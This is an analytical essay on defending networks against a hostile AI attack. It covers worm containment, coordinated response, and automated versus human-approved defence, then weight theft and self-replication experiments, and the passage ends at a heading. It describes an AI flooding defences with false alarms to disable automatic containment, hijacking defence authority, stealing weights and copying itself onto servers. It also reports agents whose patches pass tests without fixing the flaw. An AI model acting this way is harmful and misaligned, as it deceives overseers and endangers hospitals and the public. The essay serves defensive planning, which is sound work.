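Defenders can sometimes contain a worm by blocking the messages that spread it, without repairing any infected computer. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly defenders would have to react and how many networks would have to take part. The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 computers on the internet of 2001, and each infected computer tried ten random addresses a second. A defence counted as completely effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours. The criterion covered 95 per cent of runs because some worms spread faster early on by chance.

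The simulations compared two methods. In *address blacklisting*, defenders circulate the address of each infected computer, and everyone ignores messages from it. In *content filtering*, they circulate a pattern that identifies the worm, and everyone blocks any message containing that pattern. When every network took part and received each warning at the same moment, blacklisting worked if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, and filtering worked if they reacted in under two hours.

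The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. In the notation used earlier for Slammer, K is the number of new victims that each infected computer finds per second at the start:

K = 10 × 360,000 ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.00084

An infected computer therefore finds a victim about every 20 minutes (1/K). If defenders block each infected computer sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. By the same rule, defenders would have had about 53 minutes against the real Code Red, which spread more slowly than the simulated worm, and 12 seconds against Slammer. Filtering allows more time because defenders can block every copy of the worm once they have captured one, whereas they have to blacklist each infected computer separately.

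Faster worms leave defenders little time for discussion. When a worm made 100 infection attempts a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they used blacklisting, or 18 minutes if they used filtering, to hold the infection to 10 per cent. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They gave defenders two hours to react to the original worm and used filtering:

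| Who filters the worm's traffic | Share of vulnerable computers infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Customer networks in 75 per cent of the internet's separately run networks | More than 25 per cent |
| The 20 best-connected internet providers | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected internet providers | Less than 5 per cent |

A few large providers contained worms better than thousands of ordinary networks did, because the providers carry other people's traffic. The ten best-connected could filter about nine-tenths of the routes between vulnerable computers. But a fast worm, making 100 tries a second, still reached at least 18 per cent of its potential victims when the top 100 providers filtered their traffic almost instantly, because a few routes avoided all of them.

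These numbers apply to the internet of 2001 and a worm that guesses addresses. Much internet traffic is now encrypted, so providers can't read it, and filtering by content would often have to happen on the victims' own machines. Which defenders take part probably still matters more than how many do. Today the equivalents of the large providers probably include cloud companies and the makers of operating systems and security software.

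A hostile AI could also defeat filtering by rewriting its tools for every victim. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changes completely each time it spreads, filtering works no better than blacklisting. The bank might then learn very little from the hospital group's evidence about what to block. That evidence could still help if the AI reused the same servers or behaved in similar ways once inside. If the AI enters all four hundred networks at once, there is no spread between victims to stop. A warning then helps only the victims whose networks the AI has not finished attacking, such as those where it still has to find the backup server.

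### A majority that is not available yet

The defenders' chips are no use to a hospital until somebody may run a defending AI on its network and has the evidence for that AI to work on. Suppose the coalition has 99 units of computing power and the attacker has 1. By the third hour, the owners of 40 units have heard about the attack. A quarter of that capacity belongs to companies with permission to work on a victim's systems, and those companies can free 5 per cent of their chips without cutting off customers. The computing power then available for defence is

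40 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5 units

or half of what the attacker has. By the third day the figures might be 90 units, 80 per cent and 20 per cent, which gives 14.4 units. These numbers are invented, but they show how a coalition that outnumbers its attacker 99 to 1 could start the fight at a disadvantage. Assigning more chips to defence would help, and so would signing the permissions in advance.

Getting permission to act is difficult because the organizations with the most expertise often don't own the systems under attack. Lohn notes that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of America's critical infrastructure. The national government can warn them and disrupt an attacker's machines, but it doesn't run a local water company's network. Large technology and security companies already monitor their clients' systems and repair flaws in them, so a contract with such a company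 may let defenders act faster than a government order would.

The defenders are also divided between rival countries. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. If an attack on American hospitals came from hacked servers in China, officials in Washington might at first suspect the Chinese government. They would then spend the first hours of the attack arguing with China when they needed its help to shut the servers down.

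### What governments have tested and what they have announced

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel that might help with this problem. After a September 2026 summit, the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" (SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI) and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council, which used the term "AI", confirming both.

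By mid-November, a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents was still only a plan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had agreed to set it up and that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

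In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said that for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious ones. The governments would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to mention, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of trigger affects how quickly the governments could act together, because an intrusion may happen hours or months before anyone can see the harm.

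The attack on Hugging Face suggests that reporting by companies would be the slowest part of a joint response. OpenAI needed more than a week to learn that its own agents were responsible, so even a perfect hotline between Washington and Beijing could not have carried that warning sooner. Australia also waited at least ten days for OpenAI's warning about Medicare, even though it is a US ally.

A channel between the American and Chinese governments could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If Chinese officials could immediately show evidence that they too had lost control of the servers, American officials would have less reason to retaliate. They would be more likely to believe this from people they already dealt with. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Triolo also thought the channel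 could remain useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Exercises come closer to testing the response itself. In Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia organises each year, national teams defend simulated networks against a live attacking team. They practise technical work under pressure, and can discover that two teams use incompatible tools or that nobody knows whom to call. But everyone knows the date, so the exercise can't measure how well they would cope with surprise. It also doesn't require companies to disconnect real customers or ministers to decide whether to trust a rival government. An exercise that began without notice, on a weekend and with email switched off, would better test how defenders handle the problems that the NHS had.

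### Advantages of being scattered

Many separate defenders are slow to agree, but they are also hard to disable all at once. About two-thirds of England's NHS trusts reported no disruption from WannaCry, partly because their systems and settings differed, though the kill switch also helped. National systems such as NHS email were not infected. The infected trusts tended to be large, and WannaCry could spread automatically through a big Windows network once it was inside. Some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, which were hard to manage together. Smaller, separate networks can therefore limit damage, provided someone keeps each of them up to date.

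An attacker could not have stopped the whole response to WannaCry by disabling one headquarters, because the defenders were scattered and watching from different places. MalwareTech and Check Point each saw something useful without the NHS assigning them the work. When national communication failed, local staff kept going. Twenty of the 25 infected acute trusts continued to treat urgent cases all weekend, and by Tuesday only two hospitals were still sending emergency patients elsewhere.

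However, organisations that look independent may share the same software, network or cloud provider. All the infected NHS organisations had the same weakness in Windows, and the worm spread partly over the network that connects NHS sites. A flaw in a widely used cloud service could expose otherwise unconnected hospitals and banks to attack. A supplier's mistake can do similar harm, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. This concentration also helps defenders while the supplier is still trustworthy, because it can protect thousands of customers with a single change. Large suppliers are therefore both the coalition's most valuable members and the most valuable targets. An AI that planned its strike well would probably try to compromise or disable several of them first.

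### Preparations that save time

Preparation shortens the response when it settles questions that people would otherwise have to settle during the attack. The NHS could have saved up to 5 hours 39 minutes by choosing a leader beforehand and making sure every hospital knew who it was. A single place to report incidents would have made the pattern visible sooner. Defenders also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the networks under attack, and a way to check who is writing. WhatsApp groups worked in 2017, but a hostile AI could join one under a stolen name and send false instructions.

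Defenders also benefit from choosing actions that work without everyone's agreement. Suppose forty companies must each disconnect from a compromised provider, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so within two hours. The chance that all forty manage it is about 1.5 per cent, but the chance that at least thirty do is above 99 per cent. A plan that needs every company to take part is therefore a poor one, unless a few large suppliers can act for the rest.

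Sharing warnings alone may not be enough. In the original hospital example, the response took 12 hours (4 to notice, 3 to decide and 5 to act), while the AI needed 6. With four hundred victims, another organisation might notice after 1 hour and warn the hospital half an hour later. The hospital's response would then take 9.5 hours, which is still too slow. If the hospital and its suppliers had also agreed in advance what to disconnect and practised doing it, they might decide in half an hour and act in 3 hours. The response would then take 5 hours and finish an hour before the AI.

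By this standard, the US-China dialogue is so far a forum, and so is any committee that meets regularly but has no duty officer, reporting threshold or authority to act. A forum may build the trust people need to agree on those things, but it doesn't make the response faster until they do.

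## Automated defence authorised in advance, or human approval for each action

A hospital that has agreed in advance what to disconnect could also let software do it. In the original example, staff took 8 hours after noticing the attack to decide what to do and disconnect the network. If security software already runs on every machine and is authorised to disconnect it immediately, that delay shrinks to minutes, and the defence finishes before the AI does. But software with this power could also shut down a hospital that had not been hacked, by mistake or because an attacker tricked it.

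### Six actions and who may authorise them

Defensive actions differ in how many people they affect and how easy they are to undo. The order below is approximate because the same type of action can range from trivial, such as blocking one suspicious address, to serious, such as blocking all email.

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | How to undo it | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Some legitimate messages fail | Delete the rule | The network's owner |
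| Suspend an account | One person can't work | Restore access | The employer or service provider |
| Isolate a machine | Its users lose it | Reconnect it | The owner, or a security company under contract |
| Install a patch | Programs may fail wherever it runs | Remove it, if the machine still starts | The owner, or a supplier the owner allows to send updates |
| Disconnect a service | Everyone who relies on it loses it | Restart it, which may take days | Senior managers |
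| Act on another party's network | Strangers may suffer, perhaps abroad | Only that party may know how | That party, a court or a government with power there |

An organisation can authorise the first five actions because they happen on its own systems. It can delegate that authority to employees, a security company or software, but it still has duties to other people. A hospital that lets software isolate machines must make sure no patient's life depends on a machine the software can isolate.

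The victim of an attack has no such authority over the machines the attack comes from, which often belong to another victim. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, and neither contains a general exception for self-defence. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete hidden access programs from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States without asking the owners first, but that permission would have had no legal force in China. A security company can isolate a client's machine without this problem if the owner has agreed to it in advance by contract.

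### When to act without waiting

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra loss from waiting for a person to approve the response, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (L + C)

Suppose that waiting during a real attack would cost the hospital group an extra $50 million, and that disconnecting on a false alarm would cost $0.5 million. The threshold is then just under 1 per cent. If an alarm has a 2 per cent chance of being real, waiting costs $1 million on average and disconnecting costs $0.49 million, so the software should disconnect. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, waiting costs $0.25 million and disconnecting costs about $0.5 million, so the software should ask a person first.

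This makes automatic action look attractive even when 98 alarms in 100 are false, but the result depends heavily on L. If a duty officer always answers within ten minutes, waiting might cost only $1 million more, and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. L is also smaller if the action often fails. If disconnecting stops only one real attack in ten, the threshold is about 9 per cent.

A warning from another victim can raise p within seconds. Suppose the warning multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by ten. An alarm that had a 0.5 per cent chance of being real now has a chance of about 4.8 per cent, and the hospital group should act at once. Software that receives such warnings can therefore wait on a quiet day and act on the same alarm during an emergency.

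### Provoking false alarms

An attacker who knows the rule can try to lower p. Suppose the hospital group usually gets 100 alarms of a certain kind, of which 2 are real. Acting on all of them costs $49 million in false actions and saves $100 million, so the group lets the software act. The hostile AI then triggers 300 more alarms with harmless activity that looks like an attack. Only 2 of the 400 alarms are now real, so p has fallen from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

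If the hospital group notices the change, it will require human approval again, and the AI will have switched off the automatic defence without attacking it. If the group doesn't notice, the software will respond to 398 false alarms at a cost of $199 million, which is more than the damage the defence prevents.

Cheaper actions are harder to exploit in this way. If two alarms are real, an action that costs $0.5 million is worth taking automatically as long as fewer than 200 are false. If suspending an account costs $5,000 and would stop the attack just as well, the limit rises to 20,000 false alarms. The attacker may still be able to produce that many, but so much activity could reveal that something is wrong.

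### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven machines competed without human help in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each machine attacked the others' software and defended its own. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes the rules from a finalist's point of view. The final lasted 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. In each round, a program that worked perfectly earned its owner 200 points if nobody exploited it and 100 if somebody did, before any bonus for attacking others. Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, so it earned nothing in that round.

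Suppose a program will run for ten more rounds after a patch. If opponents would have exploited it in every round, the patch first loses the team 100 points and then gains it 1,000, a net gain of 900. If nobody would have exploited it, the patch loses the team 200 points. The team should therefore install a perfect patch only if the chance of exploitation is above 200 ÷ (900 + 200), or about 18 per cent.

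Deciding when the machines should patch was difficult. Team Shellphish thought it would be best to patch a program as soon as someone exploited it, but they had no reliable way to detect this, because a crash didn't prove an attack and replaying the recorded traffic was complicated. They later calculated that they would have won if they had patched each program just after attacking other teams' copies of it, on the assumption that opponents would quickly copy the attack.

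Mayhem, the winning machine, ranked sixth of seven in both attack and defence but first in keeping its programs available, according to slides by the computer scientist Jack Davidson in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*. Its designers had built a system to decide when a patch was worth applying. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, a founder of the company that made Mayhem recalls that it stopped working after round 40 but still won.

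Doing nothing was a good strategy. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* quotes the Shellphish team's estimate that a machine that connected but never made a move would have scored 255,678 points. That would have put it third, just ahead of the 254,452 points that Communications of the ACM reports for Shellphish's own machine. A table in Davidson's slides seems to explain why. It appears to count the points machines lost by defending programs that nobody exploited and the points they gained by defending programs that were exploited. Across the seven machines, the losses total about 114,000 and the gains about 49,000, and only Mayhem and the runner-up, Xandra, gained overall.

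These results depend partly on the scoring. In the ten-round example, the penalty for missing an attack is 4.5 times the penalty for a needless patch, whereas in the hospital example, the penalty for waiting through a real attack is 100 times the penalty for a false action. A hospital should therefore act on much weaker evidence than the machines needed.

DARPA's programme manager called the contest "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed is possible, and Davidson notes that machines found and patched versions of famous flaws, including the one the Slammer worm exploited, in under five minutes. The real worm had probably reached most of its victims within that time, so even these machines would have had to find the flaw before the outbreak. They also missed many flaws, and Mayhem came last of 15 when it played against human teams.

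### Patches that pass the tests

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of access to AI models. The systems faced no opponents, so the contest tested repair before an attack, not defence during one.

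ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. That is 80 per cent of the flaws they found and 68 per cent of all 63 planted, though DARPA mistakenly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found. Patches took 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and each successful task cost about $152. The finalists then turned to other software and had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

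Forty-five minutes would be quick enough in the hospital example if the patch were correct and somebody installed it immediately. But it is often hard to check automatically whether a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and ran automated tests on the patches the agents wrote. The tests checked that the program still compiled, that the input no longer triggered the flaw, and that ordinary functions still worked. Of the patches that passed, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other.

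Some of the rejected patches stopped a crash without removing its cause. One limited how often a loop could repeat when the real fault was that the loop never ended. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover, such as giving the edges of an image the wrong colours. In a hospital, a similar mistake could alter a scan without setting off an alarm. Both agents used a model from early 2025, so agents using newer models may do better.

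The contest systems varied even more, with five finalists getting between 23 and 100 per cent of their patches right. Shellphish's new system got all of its patches right, partly because it attacked each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, though Zhang and colleagues think it may also have faced easier cases. The lowest rates came from bursts of bad patches on one or two programs, which shows how quickly software can repeat a mistake. The scoring was also lenient, since a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6 per cent of its points.

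Two of the top three systems stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built much of its lead after that. An organisation that relies on automated defence therefore needs people who can take over when the system fails.

### Defending a machine while it is in use

The 2025 contest study, *Cybersecurity AI*, comes closer to a real attack, because an opponent was trying to break in while the defending agent worked. Two teams played 23 matches of 15 minutes, each with one AI agent attacking and another defending. That gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. How well the defenders did depends on what counts as a success:

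| Result | Share of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and nobody breaks in | 15.2% |

More than half of the defenders that patched a flaw also lost some service. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect them. In ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, both teams had captured the same number of targets, so the team that kept its services running better won.

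The study's 46 results are too few to show that attack and the stricter kinds of defence are equal. The true gap between the first row and the last could be from about 30 points in the attackers' favour to 4 points in the defenders'. All the agents used the same model, and two of the seven researchers work for the company that makes the tool they tested. The defenders also had full control of their machines from the start, which a security company called in during a crisis might not have.

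### The CrowdStrike outage

A defensive change can do harm without any attacker, and the largest example is an update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024. It sent a configuration file to CrowdStrike's software on customers' Windows machines. The file made the software look for a 21st value where it had only 20, and the machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often crashed again when they restarted, before they could receive the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand.

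Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1 per cent of Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. In the decision rule, the entire loss counts as C. Many separate outages would have done less harm in total, because when one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can go to the next, unless the same security software has failed at both.

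CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once, and afterwards it promised to release such files in stages. If it had sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited an hour, the fault would have crashed about 85,000. The other 99 per cent would have waited an hour for protection, which is acceptable for most flaws but far too long during an outbreak like Slammer. In an emergency the company might shorten the wait to five minutes, which should still be long enough to detect a file that crashes machines as soon as it arrives.

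A hostile AI could try to provoke an outage of this kind. If thousands of organisations used the same detector with the same rule, one convincing false alarm could make them all disconnect. Organisations that use different detectors or thresholds are harder to fool all at the same time, although some of them will respond more slowly to a real attack.

### The case for asking a person

People know things about their organisation that software may not. An administrator may recognise a sudden surge in file copying as the monthly backup, or know that a surgeon is using the machine that the software is about to isolate. People can also notice that the alarms look staged.

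Human approval matters even more if defenders can't be sure that their AI is loyal. A hostile AI that took over the automated defence would gain the authority to take any action the defence was allowed to take. It could isolate the security team's computers first and then install its own code everywhere as a "patch", and the logs would contain only actions authorised in advance.

But human approval protects people only if the reviewer has time to think. If 400 alarms arrive and each takes ten minutes to check, one reviewer needs about 67 hours to check them all, and can check only 36 in the 6 hours the AI takes to attack the hospital group. Most people would start approving requests unread, or stop answering. People also make mistakes with fewer alarms, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the company's hacking test continue after a security alert.

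The best argument for authorising automated defence in advance is that some attacks are over before anyone can read the alarm. Another is that people can think more carefully about a rule in advance than about a single request in the middle of the night. A hospital, for example, can ask its surgeons which machines must never go offline and rehearse the automated response. Advance authority therefore still involves human judgement, but it relies on people having foreseen the situation.

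The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, lists both automatic containment and containment chosen by staff as examples of incident response. Companies already sell automatic containment. Microsoft said in October 2023 that its software for cutting off hijacked accounts had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August. That is encouraging, but it is Microsoft's own count, and it doesn't include the legitimate users whom the software locked out.

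### Narrow and temporary powers

An organisation doesn't have to choose between approving every action and giving software a free hand. It can give the software small powers that expire. Take the alarm with a 0.5 per cent chance of being real, which did not justify disconnecting at a cost of $0.5 million. Suppose that figure is for a full day. Half an hour then costs about $10,400. If there is an even chance that a person will check the alarm within that half hour and stop a real attack, acting saves

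0.005 × 0.5 × $50 million = $125,000

on average, for an average cost of about $10,350. The short disconnection is clearly worthwhile even though the long one was not. (The estimate leaves out one danger, which is that the AI will realise that someone has noticed it and hurry its attacks elsewhere.)

Someone has to decide what happens if nobody answers within the half hour. If the machines reconnect automatically, an attacker can strike on a public holiday and wait for them to come back online, but if they stay disconnected, one false alarm could close a clinic for the weekend. The decision can differ by machine. An office laptop can stay off the network until Tuesday, while the system that shows nurses their patients' allergies should probably reconnect. OpenAI's plan to end tests automatically when nobody responds is an easy case, because stopping a test inconveniences only OpenAI.

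Limiting how many machines the software can isolate also helps. It might isolate at most 20 an hour and never touch those on a protected list. An attacker could use up the 20 with false alarms and then begin the real attack, so the software should call in a person when it reaches the limit. The limit could also rise when another victim sends a warning that the hospital group can verify.

Patching needs more caution than isolation, because a bad patch may be hard to detect or remove. The defensive software could immediately block the kind of message that exploits the flaw, which may inconvenience some users but gives people time to review the permanent patch. They could then install it on a few machines before the rest.

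Similar arrangements could let defenders act lawfully against some of the machines the attacker uses. A cloud company could write into its contracts that it may suspend a rented server for an hour when two independent detectors both flag the server as attacking someone. That would cover servers the hostile AI had rented under a false name and hacked servers whose owners had accepted the terms, but not a machine in another country whose owner had agreed to no such terms.

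These limits work only if the defending AI can't change them. A small, separate program should enforce them by checking each request against the list and the time limit, and the AI should have no access to that program. A hostile AI that took over the hospital group's defences could then isolate 20 machines for half an hour, but it could not shut down the hospitals.

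## Which gains from an intrusion cannot be undone

Even with rules like these, a defence will sometimes act too late, but only some of an attacker's gains are irreversible. Suppose that by midday the AI has copied the hospital group's patient records and destroyed its backups. The group can change its passwords that afternoon and buy new servers within weeks, but it can't take back the copied records.

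### Three tests

Defenders can ask three things about any gain. Can they restore the earlier state? If not, can they make the gain useless to the attacker? And can they do either before the attacker benefits? A gain is irreversible when

t_benefit < t_restore and t_benefit < t_cancel

where t_benefit is the time the attacker needs to benefit from the gain, and the other two are the times defenders need to restore the earlier state or cancel the gain. If one of these remedies is impossible, its time is infinite.

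Undoing an intrusion would mean returning both the victim and the attacker to their earlier state. A hospital with an offline backup can restore its records, but the AI still has a copy of them.

The AI can also use one gain to get another before defenders cancel the first. Suppose the AI steals a password at 9:00 and uses it at 9:10 to install a hidden program. When the hospital changes every password at noon, the stolen one stops working but the program remains, so defenders have to apply the tests to the program too.

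| Gain | Can defenders restore the earlier state? | Can they make the gain useless? | When is it too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied information | No | Sometimes | When the attacker has used it |
| Model weights | No | Only as equally good models become common | When the attacker has chips to run them |
| AI copies running independently | Only by finding every copy | Partly, by cutting off chips, power or money | When copies spread faster than defenders remove them |
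| Money | If someone can reverse the payment | By freezing it | When the attacker has spent or hidden it |
| Damaged machinery | Usually, by replacing it | By using something else | When the victim can't manage without it any longer |
| Lost lives | No | No | At once |
| Hidden access | Yes, but they may not be sure they have | By isolating or rebuilding the system | When the attacker has used it |
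| Coercive leverage | If they can remove the threat | By protecting whatever is under threat | When the victim gives in |

### Passwords and fingerprints

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, announced that intruders had copied background checks on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The files described people's relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed.

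Defenders can still block some uses of a stolen fingerprint, for example by no longer accepting fingerprints as proof of identity at government buildings. An undercover officer is harder to protect, because a foreign border guard may be able to match the officer's fingers to the stolen file. Officials told the Washington Post that the CIA withdrew some officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. This made part of the stolen information less useful, but the United States also lost the work those officers had been doing there.

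Much of what a hostile AI would copy from a bank or power company would be facts about computer systems, such as passwords and network plans. The owners can change these, although a network's layout takes much longer to change than a password. Facts about people stay true for longer and are mainly useful for deception and blackmail.

### Two thefts of digital money

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, so staff who thought they were approving a routine payment gave away control of the money. Within about three days, Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to cover its customers' balances. Two months after the theft, its chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69 per cent of the stolen money and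 had lost track of 28 per cent. Less than 4 per cent was frozen, so the thieves still had nearly all of it.

Ethereum's users did reverse an earlier theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the network. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in it to move 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a separate account. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. On 20 July, before that period ended, most of the network adopted a software change that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

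Some people wanted Ethereum to reverse the Bybit theft too. Its developers explained that this was no longer practical, because the thieves could move the money immediately and undoing their transfers would have disrupted many later, unrelated payments. In the DAO case, t_benefit was several weeks, just long enough for thousands of people to debate a reversal and agree to it. A bank that holds large transfers for a day gets the same kind of protection for a shorter time.

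### Broken machines

Stuxnet permanently damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant but only delayed the country's nuclear programme. It changed the speed at which the centrifuges spun while showing the operators normal readings. Analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran had the parts and skills to do this within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

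The centrifuges were replaceable, like Viasat's ruined modems. Damage to machinery lasts longer if few factories make the equipment, or if the attack destroys so much that the victims compete for the same spare parts.

Lost lives fail the first two tests immediately. If patients die because a hospital's systems are down, nothing the defenders do later can bring them back. But the deaths don't in themselves give the AI more computing power or control, so the worst loss in the table may do little for an attacker whose goal is to rule.

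### An intruder who may still be inside

Defenders can remove hidden access if they know where it is. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into several US telephone companies. It copied records of people's calls and could listen to some calls. That December, an official at the US cyber defence agency said the government could not be certain the intruders were gone. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of the month that their networks were clear, and Senator Maria Cantwell later asked both companies for documents to prove it.

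Such proof is hard to provide because a failed search has two explanations. Suppose there is an even chance that an intruder remains, and a search would find it 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the intruder is still there falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would lower this to about 4 per cent. But if all four hundred victims in the story ran both searches and found nothing, the AI would probably still have access to about 15 of them. A second search with the same tools may miss the same things. Rebuilding every machine from trusted copies is more reliable but expensive, and it requires confidence that the copies are clean.

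Uncertainty about hidden access also gives the attacker leverage. A power company that can't rule out an intruder has to take a threat more seriously, even if the attacker is bluffing. This leverage disappears when the company closes the way in or can run its equipment without the network.

Leverage based on a secret can last longer, because a victim who pays to have stolen files deleted can't check that the attacker deleted them. The victim can end the threat by publishing the secret, but that causes the harm it was trying to avoid. Concessions have to be assessed separately, because closing the way in doesn't recover the chips or money that a frightened government has already handed over.

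### What stolen weights are worth

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with them and enough suitable chips can run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, points out that a thief can reuse a stolen model, retrain it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. The developer can cancel a stolen password but has no way to change the weights on someone else's disk.

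A thief also avoids the developer's monitoring, which runs on the developer's machines. Safety training is part of the weights, so it is stolen with them, but simple changes to a model can bypass its safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the thief is the hostile model itself, its safety training has presumably already failed.

Stolen weights, however, do nothing without chips. The thief can hide them, sell them or wait until it has somewhere to run them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, expect weight theft to become less important as models get more of their ability from computation during use. Besides the weights, an attacker would then need many chips for as long as it was working. That is a reason to doubt that a small attacker could use the best models well, but the AI in the story, with 160,000 H100-equivalents, would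 have little difficulty.

Stolen weights also lose their advantage as other models catch up. AISI estimated that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download something similar to today's best model in roughly that time. The theft still can't be undone, but the attacker's lead won't last unless it uses those months to gain something else.

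Nobody can recall stolen weights, so most of the defence has to come before the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to improve AI security. Two of their top ten priorities use special hardware to protect weights, one while the model is running and the other in a tamper-resistant module. The top priority was a national policy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI.

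### What a self-sustaining copy needs

An AI that runs on its developer's service can lose everything when the developer closes its account. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), when METR first described autonomous replication in 2023, it asked whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems, but did not require the agent to steal its weights. An agent could pass by setting up more agents that used OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could then have stopped all of them.

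METR's rogue replication threat model, published in 2024, concerns agents that acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To do this for long, they need stolen or openly released weights that they can run outside the developer's control. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying there for long periods. An AI that lacks any of these abilities will eventually depend on somebody who can stop it.

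Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the middle of this process. They told a model to break into a named server, find its login details, and install a working copy of an AI model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, installed a copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start, and each new copy launched the next attack.

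Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but it was installing a Qwen model and had no access to its own weights. A closed model that can't steal its own weights could still leave weaker models running on the machines it breaks into. These might serve its purposes, but they would not preserve its abilities.

The experiment made several steps easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no security software, stored its login details where the flaw exposed them, and had enough AI chips and disk space for the model. The agents did not have to earn money or survive a clean-up. Outside the experiment, agents would also have to find such servers themselves, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The results are good evidence that current models can copy themselves onto weak servers, but they do not show how long the copies would last.

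Each installation took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour and nobody removed any, one copy would become more than 1,000 in ten hours. More realistically, growth is limited by how many suitable machines each copy finds before defenders find it. As with a worm, the population dies out if each copy installs fewer than one successor on average. If a copy needs 10 days to install one, defenders can wipe out the population by removing copies after 5 days on average, without having to find them all at once.

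### Removing dispersed copies

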